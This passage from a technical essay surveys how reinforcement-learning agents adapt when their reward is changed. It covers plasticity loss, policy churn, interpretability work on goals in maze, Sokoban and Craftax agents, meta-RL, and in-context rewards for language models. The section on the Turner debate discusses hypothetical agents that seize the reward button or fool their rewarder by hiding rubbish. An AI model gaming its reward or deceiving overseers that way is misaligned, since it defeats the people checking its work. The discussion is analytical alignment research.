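*HackAtari* lets users replace a game's reward with a function that reads the console's memory, so it can reward events that the score ignores. One function for Skiing gives 100 points for each gate the player passes. Another, written by ChatGPT 3.5 for Seaquest, gives 0.1 for rescuing a diver and 0.05 for destroying an enemy, with penalties for collisions and low oxygen. It was meant to encourage more peaceful play, although it still rewards shooting. PPO agents learned to earn the Seaquest reward, but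 they were trained separately for it and had no earlier behaviour to unlearn.

The 2024 experiment closest to relearning changed the traffic in Freeway but kept the reward the same. It used C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns, and the agent had to choose an action on every frame. When trained only on the ordinary game, the agent failed to learn it within 10 million steps, because random moves almost never got the chicken across the road. When it trained for the first 7 million steps with the cars stopped, it learned the ordinary game in the remaining 3 million. Earlier training can thus determine whether an agent learns a task in the time available, if a fresh network would hardly ever find a reward.

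None of these studies trains an agent under one Atari reward, changes only the reward, and measures how long the agent takes to relearn compared with a fresh network. The delays calculated earlier for Breakout are therefore still estimates based on the design of the training program, unchecked by such an experiment. HackAtari could be used to run one.

### Networks that learn less each time

Trained networks have done worse in tests with repeated changes. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a Rainbow agent play five or ten Atari games in rotation, usually for 20 million frames per game. The agent kept its weights and memory throughout. Some experiments lasted two billion interactions and 50 days. The agent played reasonably well on its first visit to a game. On most later visits it learned more slowly and ended with a lower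 score, and in some games it eventually stopped improving.

Forgetting alone cannot explain Rainbow's decline. An agent that had forgotten a game completely but could still learn normally would reach its first-visit score again every time, and Rainbow fell below that level. Old records in the memory cannot explain it either, because the memory held only a million frames, a twentieth of one visit. DQN deteriorated in the same way. However, Abbas and colleagues used first-visit scores to represent an agent with reset weights instead of running one. They averaged only five runs in their main experiment and warned that such failures need not always occur.

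When the agent instead rotated through versions of a single game, the results varied by game. In Breakout, it again got worse, especially in versions that let the player steer or catch the ball. In Freeway, it learned faster on later visits and passed its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in every version but one. Similarity between tasks therefore seems to protect a network somewhat, but it is hard to predict how much similarity is enough.

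A reward edit is mild by that measure, since the screens and the movement of objects stay the same. But after the edit, the network must give different outputs for the same inputs. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe this as the condition in which plasticity loss occurs most reliably, because the network has to overwrite its earlier predictions.

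In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023) isolate the effect of changing a network's prediction targets fairly well. They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved its policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, they collected states and calculated the returns that the policy earned from them. A network then learned to predict these returns, one policy after another, with 1,000 training iterations for each. The game stayed the same, and only the policy and the states it visited changed. Networks with fresh weights fitted every set of returns, but the network that kept its weights took longer and longer to do so, even though earlier sets should have taught it useful features. Exploration does not complicate this result, but the network was trained on 20 sets of targets in a row, whereas an engineer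 may edit a reward only once.

### Why the weights stop moving

In the rotation experiment, Abbas and colleagues traced the problem to the units inside the network. Most Atari networks use *rectified linear units*, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise:

$$h = \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the input to the unit, $w$ its weights and $b$ a constant. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\ell$, which measures the network's error:

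$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\,x_i & \text{if } w\cdot x + b > 0\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the sum is negative for every input the agent receives, the unit always outputs zero and its incoming weights get no correction, however large the error is. Late in the experiment, fewer than 1% of the units in the layers that estimate values were active, and the gradients had shrunk almost to zero while the error had grown. On the tenth visit to the game Alien, the weights changed only 20% as much as on the first. In an agent that played only Alien, the corresponding figure was 75%, and that agent had less left to correct because its error was falling.

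The optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, can cause this damage itself. The popular optimiser Adam divides a running average of recent gradients, $\hat m$, by the square root of a running average of their squares, $\hat v$:

$$\text{update} = \alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon}$$

With the usual settings, $\hat m$ follows a change much faster than $\hat v$. Suppose the gradient has been steady at 0.01 and jumps to 1 after an edit. Ten updates later, $\hat m$ is about 0.65 but $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is only 0.10, so if $\epsilon$ is negligible, each step is about 6.5 times its normal size. Steps that large can push many units permanently below zero. Lyle and colleagues trained a network to memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, and saw this happen each time they shuffled the labels. A larger $\epsilon$ and a faster update of $\hat v$ prevented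 it. DQN already uses a large $\epsilon$, and its error clipping should also make the jump smaller.

Weight growth during training may also slow relearning. The Adam optimizer normally changes a weight by a roughly fixed amount per step, so a weight of 10 needs about ten times as many steps to reach zero as a weight of 1.

Sharper loss surfaces can slow learning even when every unit is active. Imagine the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, with training moving downhill. Near a minimum, let $e$ be the distance from the best value in one direction and $\lambda$ the curvature in that direction. A gradient step of size $\eta$ then changes $e$ to

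$$e \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,e$$

If $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, the step overshoots so far that the error grows. The steepest direction, with curvature $\lambda_{\max}$, therefore limits the step size to $2/\lambda_{\max}$, which slows progress in the flattest direction. If the steepest direction is 10 times as curved as the flattest, the error in the flattest direction can halve in about three steps. If it is 1,000 times as curved, halving takes about 350 steps.

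Lyle and colleagues compared a network trained on changing targets with one whose weights they moved the same distances in random directions. Training made the loss landscape sharper than random movement did, and corrections for one input increasingly interfered with those for others. Moving away from the carefully chosen starting weights therefore did not fully explain why the trained network became less able to learn new targets.

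To measure plasticity, they used a separate test. They took the weights $\theta_t$ reached at some point in training, ran the optimiser for 2,000 steps on an arbitrary new target, and recorded the remaining loss:

$$\mathcal{P}(\theta_t) = b - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big]$$

Here $\theta_t^*$ is the weights after those steps, $b$ is a fixed baseline, and the average is over many random targets. They used this test to check several proposed causes, including weight size, the number of inactive units and the variety of the network's features. None of them explained the loss of plasticity by itself, and plasticity often declined without inactive units. The curvature of the loss on new tasks appeared to matter more, especially in networks that learn values. This does not contradict the rotation experiment, where many units were inactive, but it means that counting active units is not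 enough to show that a network can still learn well.

The test may also exaggerate how hard it is to relearn after an ordinary reward edit. Its targets vary almost randomly from one screen to the next, whereas the values of a Breakout position under the flipped reward depend on features the trained network already has.

### Restoring the ability to learn

Abbas and colleagues changed the units so that they could not all become inactive. A *concatenated* rectified unit produces two outputs from one sum $z$, $\max(0,z)$ and $\max(0,-z)$, and one of them is active unless $z$ is zero. With these units, the agent matched or exceeded its first-visit performance on later visits in all five games. Networks kept their plasticity with either half or double the weights in most layers, and the new units had no general advantage on a single game learned from scratch. The change therefore seems to act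 on plasticity itself. It did not prevent forgetting, so the agent still had to relearn each game on every visit.

Lyle and colleagues had more success with changes that smooth the loss landscape than with random disturbances of the weights. One of the best was *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals in a layer to a standard range for each input. Adding it to a standard DQN significantly improved the agent's Atari scores. The rewards stayed the same throughout, so the result doesn't show how much faster the agent would respond to a reward edit.

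The method of Nikishin and colleagues, *plasticity injection*, adds new trainable weights without disturbing the agent's behaviour. It freezes the last layers of the network, $h_\theta$, and adds two identical copies of a freshly initialised set, of which only the first continues to learn:

$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

At first the two copies cancel, so every prediction stays the same. If the agent then improves more than an untreated one, lack of plasticity was probably limiting its learning. Nikishin and colleagues tested plasticity injection with a variant of DQN on 57 Atari games with unchanged rewards. In Phoenix, it doubled the final score, and the network seemed to have lost its plasticity after only about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, it helped towards the end of training. It made no difference in Robotank, where the agent was still learning well,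 or in Assault, where further progress required an action that had previously been irrelevant. Across all games, the method scored 20% higher than other ways of dealing with plasticity loss during training.

The Phoenix result shows that a network can lose plasticity before anyone changes the reward. A network may therefore be less able to adapt to a reward edit made late in training than to one made early.

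After an edit, though, the frozen layers keep contributing the old values, a disadvantage of injection that these tests could not reveal. If the value of a position changes from 10 to −10, the new layers have to supply −20, whereas fresh layers alone would have to supply only −10. An older remedy, which Nikishin and others proposed in 2022, avoids this by periodically resetting the last layers to random weights and letting the agent relearn from its memory. Performance drops for a while after each reset, and if the engineer has not relabelled the memory, the reset network will learn the old reward again.

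Making more updates per step of play could speed up relearning, but Nikishin and colleagues cite evidence that the number of updates per step strongly affects plasticity loss, as do the learning rate and network size. An engineer who increases the number of updates to shorten the delay after one reward edit may therefore make the next edit harder for the agent to learn.

### Frequent flips and slow adaptation

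However, the preferred actions of DQN-style agents change quickly. In 2022, Tom Schaul and colleagues described *policy churn*, in which the highest-valued action changes in many states within a few updates. In typical Atari agents, a single update changed it in roughly a tenth of all states. If the changes were spread evenly, the preferred action in an average state would change about 25,000 times during the 250,000 updates it takes DQN to clear old rewards from its memory. Yet by the earlier estimate, the agent might keep breaking bricks for half of that period.

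These facts are compatible because most of the flips are not caused by the new reward. The network uses the same weights for every state, so each update also changes values outside the batch it learns from. In many of the affected states, the two best actions have nearly equal values. In Breakout, for example, when the ball is far from the paddle, moving left now or a moment later makes almost no difference to the score. A tiny change in the values is enough to reverse the order of the two actions, and a later update may restore it.

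Suppose each update disturbs the difference between two action values by up to 0.1 in either direction, and later updates cancel this disturbance. Suppose also that a reward edit reduces the lead of the originally preferred action by 0.001 per update. In a state with a lead of 0.05, the preferred action flips often, both before and after the edit. In a state with a lead of 2, such as the fork in the corridor, the preferred action stays the same for about 1,900 updates, until the lead has fallen to 0.1. The average number of flips per update could remain constant throughout, even though the agent is adapting.

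Schaul and colleagues suggested that churn is a useful form of exploration and that deliberately random moves matter less than researchers had assumed. Churn could shorten the waiting times calculated earlier for rewards that the old policy never encounters, but mainly where each necessary action is already valued almost as highly as the best one. Churn would rarely make an action with a much lower stored value the highest-valued one. To detect adaptation, an experimenter would need to check whether flips favour the actions that are better under the new reward, and compare them with the flips of an agent whose reward has not changed.

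## Looking for a goal inside model-free networks, 2022 to 2025

If a trained network stored its objective in one place, as a planner stores its reward model, an engineer could replace only the objective, without retraining. From 2022 onwards, researchers argued about whether model-free training produces an objective stored this way, and examined the internals of several small networks to find out.

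### What reward does to a network

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained with reinforcement learning. He reasoned that a reward changes the network's weights so that certain actions become more likely in similar situations, and that nothing in this update gives the network the aim of obtaining reward. He later limited the argument to policy gradient methods.

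In one of Turner's examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing images of rubbish and bins as it does this, so the updates strengthen links such as the one from seeing rubbish in the middle of its view to grasping. The robot may later learn what the button does, but Turner saw no reason why it would seize the button, because no update had strengthened a computation aimed at getting it pressed. He reserved the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. The robot would qualify if it pressed the button and left the rubbish on the floor.

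Convergence theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Watkins and Dayan's theorem implies that Q-learning would eventually learn the correct value of pressing the button, provided the agent explores endlessly. Turner objected that no real agent explores like that, because one that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

If Turner is right, a reward edit doesn't contradict anything in the trained network, because the network contains learned responses but no reference to the rule that rewarded them. This description is less accurate for DQN, which maximises predicted reward, but its predictions are of the old reward until training corrects them.

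### Replies to Turner

Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, thought that gradient descent would often find reward-seeking policies. A system that understands the world well will tend to earn more by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. For example, the person at the button might sometimes be fooled by a robot that pushes the rubbish under a rug. A robot that predicts the button presses collects those rewards too, so training favours it. Christiano argued that limited exploration would produce an agent that pursues the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he considered an extremely strong condition. Another participant answered that the two may well match in the first examples an agent encounters, and that the agent could end up pursuing the task, the reward or both.

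Richard Ngo accepted the central point, which resembled one he had made himself, but thought Turner had stated it far too strongly. Turner had written that any reasoning based on the premise that agents optimise reward was suspect until supported in another way. Ngo replied that fewer people were making the mistake than Turner supposed, including in mainstream reinforcement learning. A researcher can say that an agent maximises reward and mean only that the training algorithm selects for that behaviour. One commenter suggested the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, which avoids most of the objections. This claim is also enough for the Atari case, since a frozen Breakout network can't detect that hitting a brick now brings a penalty.

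The writer Gwern Branwen raised an objection that bears more directly on reward edits, because it concerns agents trained on tasks that keep changing. Imagine two levers, of which the left pays 1 and the right pays nothing. A simple network without any inputs learns to choose left. If the levers swap, it goes on choosing left, and further training first has to undo the old preference. Now give the history of rewards to a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and let the levers swap many times during training. This network can learn that a run of zeros means the levers have changed places. With its weights frozen, it might pick the wrong lever five times and then switch. (The five is Branwen's illustration and doesn't come from an experiment.)

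The same policy gradient method can train both networks, so the method alone does not determine whether the trained agent will follow a changed reward. Unlike the other network, the recurrent network receives its rewards as an input and was trained on swaps, but it need not contain a goal of obtaining reward. Branwen himself remarks that once the network has solved the problem, it could be replaced by a one-line rule that reverses the last choice when recent rewards are too low.

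### Retargeting an internal search

Turner described a trained network as a collection of strengthened responses, which leaves no obvious place to insert a new objective. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) considered networks that instead choose actions by searching internally for plans that serve a goal. He argued that with good enough tools for reading such a network, researchers could find its search process and its representation of what they want it to pursue, then connect the two. He called this "Just Retarget the Search". The effect would be like changing the exit's reward from 4 to 1 for a planner in the corridor.

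The proposal assumes that the network contains a search that can accept different goals, and that the network represents the desired goal in a form people can recognise. Either assumption could be false. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent*, which describes a later attempt to find such goals in a toy setting, separates the problem of locating the part that sets the search's goal from the problem of knowing how the network encodes the goal people want. Someone also has to choose the right goal. Wentworth left open how to do that, and did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligent system.

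Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, doubted that trained networks would search this way. Search takes a lot of computation, and training favours networks that do well with little. Even if a network compared ten plans, or a million, most of the work would be in generating good candidates, and the shortcuts that generate them may work only for the old goal.

A* search, a standard method for finding routes, makes the difficulty concrete. It examines positions $n$ in order of

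$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps taken to reach $n$, and $h(n)$ is a quick estimate of the number still to go. Put the agent in the middle of a straight passage with its goal ten steps to the east. Every square on the way east has $f = 10$, and the first square to the west has $f = 12$, so the search goes straight to the goal. Now move the goal ten steps to the west but leave the old estimate in place. The search examines all ten squares to the east before it tries the west, and needs 20 squares instead of 10. In a passage this short it still succeeds. In a large problem with a fixed budget of computation, it could run out before it looked in the right direction.

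Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own shortcuts. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which is a usable estimate for any start and any goal. Another commenter answered with the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose search depends on specialised knowledge of which positions win. To make it aim for as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, an engineer would have to discard that knowledge, including its tables of solved endgames, and probably run a new learning process to replace it. If trained networks resemble Stockfish, an engineer could replace the goal quickly but then wait a long time for competent behaviour.

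### One activation in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, looked for goals in a real model-free network. Langosco and colleagues had trained the 3.5-million-weight network with PPO for 200 million steps. It takes an image of a maze as input and moves a mouse through the maze. During training, it received a reward of 10 when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always within the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

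Across 5,239 runs in which the route to the cheese split off from the route to the corner, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese improved the prediction even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. An agent that purely maximised discounted reward would ignore that distance, because walls make it irrelevant to the length of the walk. This finding supports the weaker version of Turner's claim, at least for mazes unlike those in training.

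About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers compared these grids for the same maze with the cheese in different places and picked out 11 channels whose positive values followed the cheese. They tested these channels on 200 mazes by overwriting them with the values the network computes for a different maze. The most probable action at the split changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

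The result was less clear when averaged over all open squares. The same replacement changed the action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese positions matched and by 1.26% when they were random. Overwriting 11 other channels, chosen at random, changed the probabilities by about 0.6% and 0.5%, respectively. The first set of channels therefore carries information about where the cheese is, but also something else that affects the mouse's movements.

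The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations at that point in the network unchanged. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the altered activation. This required no further training, although the researchers had tuned the value of 5.5 by hand on one maze.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the *normalized path probability*:

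$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ are the $t$ moves on the shortest path from the start to the target, and the mouse makes move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. The exponent turns the product into a geometric mean, a typical probability per step, so the result doesn't automatically shrink as the path gets longer. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels, using a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

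These figures are much higher than the chance of a perfect walk. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would make all ten without an error about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% of the time at 0.695, though it might still arrive after a pause or a wrong turn. The averages also include squares near the mouse's usual route to the corner. The mouse would have approached these squares anyway, and squares far from the route were harder to target. However, in a further test with seven of the channels, the edit raised the probability of the target, compared with the unmodified network, at every distance from the route.

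Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that they had not found. Real cheese in the image feeds into all of these circuits, whereas the edit affects 11 channels and the rest of the network still processes a maze with no cheese in it. The crudeness of the edit might also explain part of the difference, since one large number may not resemble the pattern that real cheese produces.

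A small internal change can therefore redirect a model-free network at once, though only partially. The edit moves the place where the network acts as if there were cheese, but it doesn't provide a new objective, such as avoiding cheese or visiting every square. In a related experiment, the researchers subtracted a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese, and usually acted as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector didn't change how often the mouse took the path to the cheese. If an engineer changed the reward to penalise cheese, subtracting the vector would remove the attraction without teaching the mouse to keep away.

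The edit also does not show that gradient descent would find an equally small change. Training adjusts weights, and this convolutional network applies the same weights at every position of the grid, so no single weight raises channel 55 at only one square. The redundancy could also slow retraining, because several circuits would have to stop responding to the cheese. Mini and colleagues did not retrain the network on a new reward, so the experiment does not measure how quickly it would relearn.

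### A planner that nobody programmed

The maze network might just follow a signal from the cheese. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied Sokoban, a game in which responding to the nearest attractive object often fails. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid but cannot pull the boxes, so one careless move can make a level impossible to solve.

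Their agent has no built-in model of the game. It is a recurrent network that passes information through its three layers three times before each move. After training it for 250 million steps, the researchers looked for plans with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For every square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it later in the level and from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network had computed something about its own future moves.

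Together, the predictions for the whole board form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop during the first moves of a level. The network extended some routes forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets, worked on several at once, and dropped those that turned out to be blocked. This resembles bidirectional search, which searches for a path from both ends until the two parts meet. The comparison rests on inspecting examples, so it is less certain than the existence of the plans. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the routes became more accurate.

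To find out whether the agent uses the plans, the researchers changed them. Each probe has a vector $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$, and adding it to the activations $g_{x,y}$ at a square pushes the network towards that answer:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could. On the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the required direction. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

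| Route changed | Vectors from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Untrained probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Untrained probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Results with untrained probes varied widely between sets of vectors, but the trained probes did better in every layer. So the plans influence what the agent does. Bush and colleagues also found that the plans became readable during training at about the time the agent started to benefit from extra thinking time.

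In every successful trial, however, the intervention changed only the route, and the boxes still ended up on the targets. This network plans, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it has a replaceable goal. It might not have one because every level in its training had the same objective, so the network did not need to store that objective separately from the procedure for reaching it. If the network always extends routes backwards from target squares, the goal is part of the search procedure. By contrast, programmers give a built-in planner its reward model, and a universal value function accepts different goals because they varied during its training.

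If an engineer now penalised boxes on targets, this agent, with frozen weights, would presumably keep planning competently to put them there. The engineer could disrupt each plan by adding "never" vectors throughout the level, but that amounts to steering the agent from outside. If training continued, an update that weakens the link between target squares and planned pushes would apply across the whole board, because the weights are shared. This might make relearning fast, or it might damage the planning that the new task also needs. Bush and colleagues did not test this.

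### Transplanting a new objective

A network trained on a game with many objectives may be more likely to represent them separately from its general skills. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) describes an attempt to find and replace the goals of an agent trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. In the game, the agent collects materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and it earns a reward the first time it completes each of a long list of achievements. The agent was a model-free transformer, the type of network behind language models, with about 5 million weights, trained with PPO for a billion steps.

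The first attempt, as in Sokoban, used probes to predict the agent's next achievement, the next item it would gather or make, and the next square it would interact with. Their accuracy was high, but probes given only the game's own description of the scene did about as well, since an agent standing beside a tree with an empty inventory will probably collect wood next. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals. The author concluded that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. However, the probes were linear and tested only the listed goals, so the network could still represent other goals, or encode these in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

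The second attempt changed weights instead of activations:

1. The author continued the agent's training for 50 million steps under a new reward, such as one given only for killing cows, with a strong penalty on changes to the weights.
2. The weights that had changed most went into a copy of the original agent, which otherwise stayed the same.
3. The author measured the copy's average score under the new reward over 1,000 episodes.

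The twelve new rewards were for hunting four kinds of creature, gathering four materials, making torches or arrows, and placing stone on water or lava. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the network) was enough for the copy to match the fully retrained agent. Retraining with different random seeds changed many of the same weights. The sets of weights for hunting zombies and for hunting skeletons overlapped considerably. When two sets were transplanted together, the agent mostly pursued both objectives.

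The author interprets these results as evidence of partially retargetable "goal-specific reflexes". Retraining the agent to gather coal may only have strengthened responses that already led it to coal, without changing any general process that could serve an arbitrary goal. This interpretation is close to Turner's account of what reward produces in an agent, but the author calls the evidence on goal-relevant weights inconclusive and the research, which covers one agent in one game, preliminary. The penalty on weight changes also encouraged small differences, so part of the sparseness comes from the method. The new rewards mostly singled out things the agent already did in the ordinary game, and none of them punished an old habit, as flipping the sign of a reward would.

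The 50 million steps were 5% of the original training, far less than starting again would take but still a lot of play for a difference of only 500 to 50,000 weights. The write-up doesn't report how early in those steps the agent's behaviour changed, so 50 million is only an upper limit on the number needed. Even a small final change can take a long time to find. The Q-learning agent in the corridor had only ten stored values to correct, and it needed 110 walks before it changed its choice.

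Transplanting still requires retraining the first time, because the author could identify the right weights only by comparing the agent before and after. An engineer who had saved the weights for each of the twelve objectives could later switch between them immediately, but a thirteenth objective would need its own training.

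## Language models and agents that adapt without retraining, 2016 to 2026

With saved weights, an engineer can switch only between objectives for which a network has already been trained. The recurrent network in Branwen's two-lever example does not have this limit, because it reads each reward as it arrives. Two research groups built networks of this kind in 2016, and researchers later studied whether language models can use scores in their prompts the same way.

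### Training a network to learn from its own rewards

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks on long series of related tasks. At each step the network receives the usual observation, its last action and the reward that followed. A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over a whole run on one task. The task changes from run to run, so no fixed behaviour earns much reward overall. Training therefore favours weights that make the network use its first few rewards to identify the task.

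Researchers call this *meta-reinforcement learning*. The trained policy depends on everything that has happened in the run so far:

$$m_t = f_\theta(m_{t-1},\, x_t,\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid m_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action and $r_t$ the reward. The weights $\theta$ change slowly, and only during training. The hidden state $m_t$ is the set of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. It summarises the history, and the function $f_\theta$ updates it at every step. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weight updates as slow learning and the changes in the hidden state as fast adaptation.

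Unlike DQN, these networks receive the reward as an input when they choose an action. When Wang and colleagues removed only the reward input, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. A reward edit can therefore affect such a network immediately, even with frozen weights, if it changes the rewards the network receives. If the engineer changed only the copy that the training algorithm uses, the frozen network would behave as before.

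### Two arms that swap

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the other pays 1 on 10%, and the two rates occasionally swap. A network without inputs has learned to pull the left arm 99% of the time. After a swap, with its weights frozen, it keeps doing so and earns about 0.11 per pull. If training continues with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, the earlier formula for two actions gives about 680 updates before it pulls the right arm half the time.

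A player who reads the rewards can do much better. Let $b$ be the probability that the left arm is currently the better one. A reward from the left arm multiplies the odds $b/(1-b)$ by 9, because the good arm is nine times as likely to pay, and a pull that pays nothing divides them by 9. The player then allows for a swap before the next pull, which happens with probability $h$:

$$b \leftarrow (1-h)\,b + h\,(1-b)$$

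If the arms swap once in 50 pulls on average, $b$ settles at about 0.98 during a long run of rewards. After a swap, the first pull without a reward lowers it to 0.82 and the second to 0.34, so the player changes arms. The left arm still gives a reward occasionally, which raises the average delay to about 2.3 pulls.

| Average time between swaps | Unrewarded pulls in a row before the player changes arms |
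|---|---|
| 10 pulls | 1 |
| 50 pulls | 2 |
| 1,000 pulls | 4 |

A player who assumes that the arms never swap reacts far more slowly. After 50 pulls of the good arm, this player needs about 50 more to cancel out the evidence for it. Training a network only on arms that never change would not reward it for reacting faster.

The player also benefits from knowing that one arm is good whenever the other is bad. A Q-learning agent stores the two values separately. After a swap, its value for the left arm would fall towards 0.1, but its value for the right arm would still be 0.1, so it would have little reason to try the right arm.

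Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with arms whose payoffs jumped rarely in some episodes and often in others. The network could tell which kind of episode it was in only from the rewards. With frozen weights, it lost less reward than both standard bandit algorithms and a rule with the best fixed learning rate. Learning rates fitted to its choices were higher in the episodes with frequent jumps, as expected from the calculation above.

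### How far the learned adaptation reaches

In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network saw two unfamiliar pictures side by side. Choosing one brought a reward of 1 throughout the episode, and choosing the other brought −1. The successful networks chose correctly from the second trial onwards, whichever picture they had tried first. If an engineer reversed the sign of these rewards before an episode, such a network would learn to choose the other picture. But even with the best settings and the better of two architectures, only 43% of training runs produced a network that performed this well.

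Another task tested whether the network could plan. Each of two actions usually led to its own place and occasionally to the other one, and one place gave rewards far more often. If an action leads to a reward by the unusual route, an agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose it again. A planner will choose the other action, because it usually leads to the rewarded place. The network behaved like the planner, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Wang and colleagues caution that other explanations fit this behaviour. For example, the network might have learned a rule that links each rewarding place to an action, without working out the consequences at each move.

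Duan and colleagues compared their network with human-designed algorithms for slot machines. With ten arms and 100 pulls, the network earned 83.5 on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method with strong theoretical guarantees, and 49.9 for random choice. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9, against 463.7 for the Gittins index. The same network matched the Gittins index after learning to imitate it, so it could represent a better strategy than the slow reinforcement learning had found.

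The approach also works in much richer environments. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested DeepMind's Adaptive Agent on 30 hand-made tasks not used in its training. Both the agent and human players improved over repeated trials, and on most tasks the agent's score rose at least as fast as theirs.

In all these experiments the new task resembled the training tasks. Wang and colleagues found that networks trained on arms with linked payoffs did worse when the payoffs were independent. Adding a reward input to a Breakout agent would do little if bricks had earned points in every training game, because the network would never have needed to learn what to do when hitting them lost points.

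### Goals and scores in a prompt

A language model writes text one piece at a time. It computes the probabilities of the next piece from its *context*, which contains the user's instructions and whatever it has written so far. Developers train it first to predict ordinary text and then to follow instructions. An instruction then has the same role as the goal in a goal-conditioned agent. If a user types "aim for the lowest possible score", the input changes, and the model can behave differently from the first word without any change to its weights.

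A user can also put rewards into the context. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave a model a numerical score after each answer and then asked it to try again with all its earlier answers and scores in the context. The answers improved as the context grew, even when the same model produced the scores. Song and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they run.

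In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that conclusion by reversing, randomising or removing the scores. Across six models and four benchmarks, these changes had only a small effect on the improvement, even when the researchers prompted the models to reason about the rewards. Most of the improvement probably came from the earlier answers and the task description, which already indicates what a good answer looks like. Wang and colleagues' network, by contrast, could do nothing without its rewards. If a user reverses the scores to give a language model the opposite goal, the model may keep improving at the original task, whereas a written instruction could work immediately. Kwon and colleagues tested only models that received raw pairs of answers and scores, so other ways of presenting feedback might work better.

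### Habits that outlast an instruction or a reward

An instruction changes the input but leaves the effects of earlier reinforcement learning in the weights. When developers train a language model this way, they often add a penalty of strength $\tau$ for drifting from the original model. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

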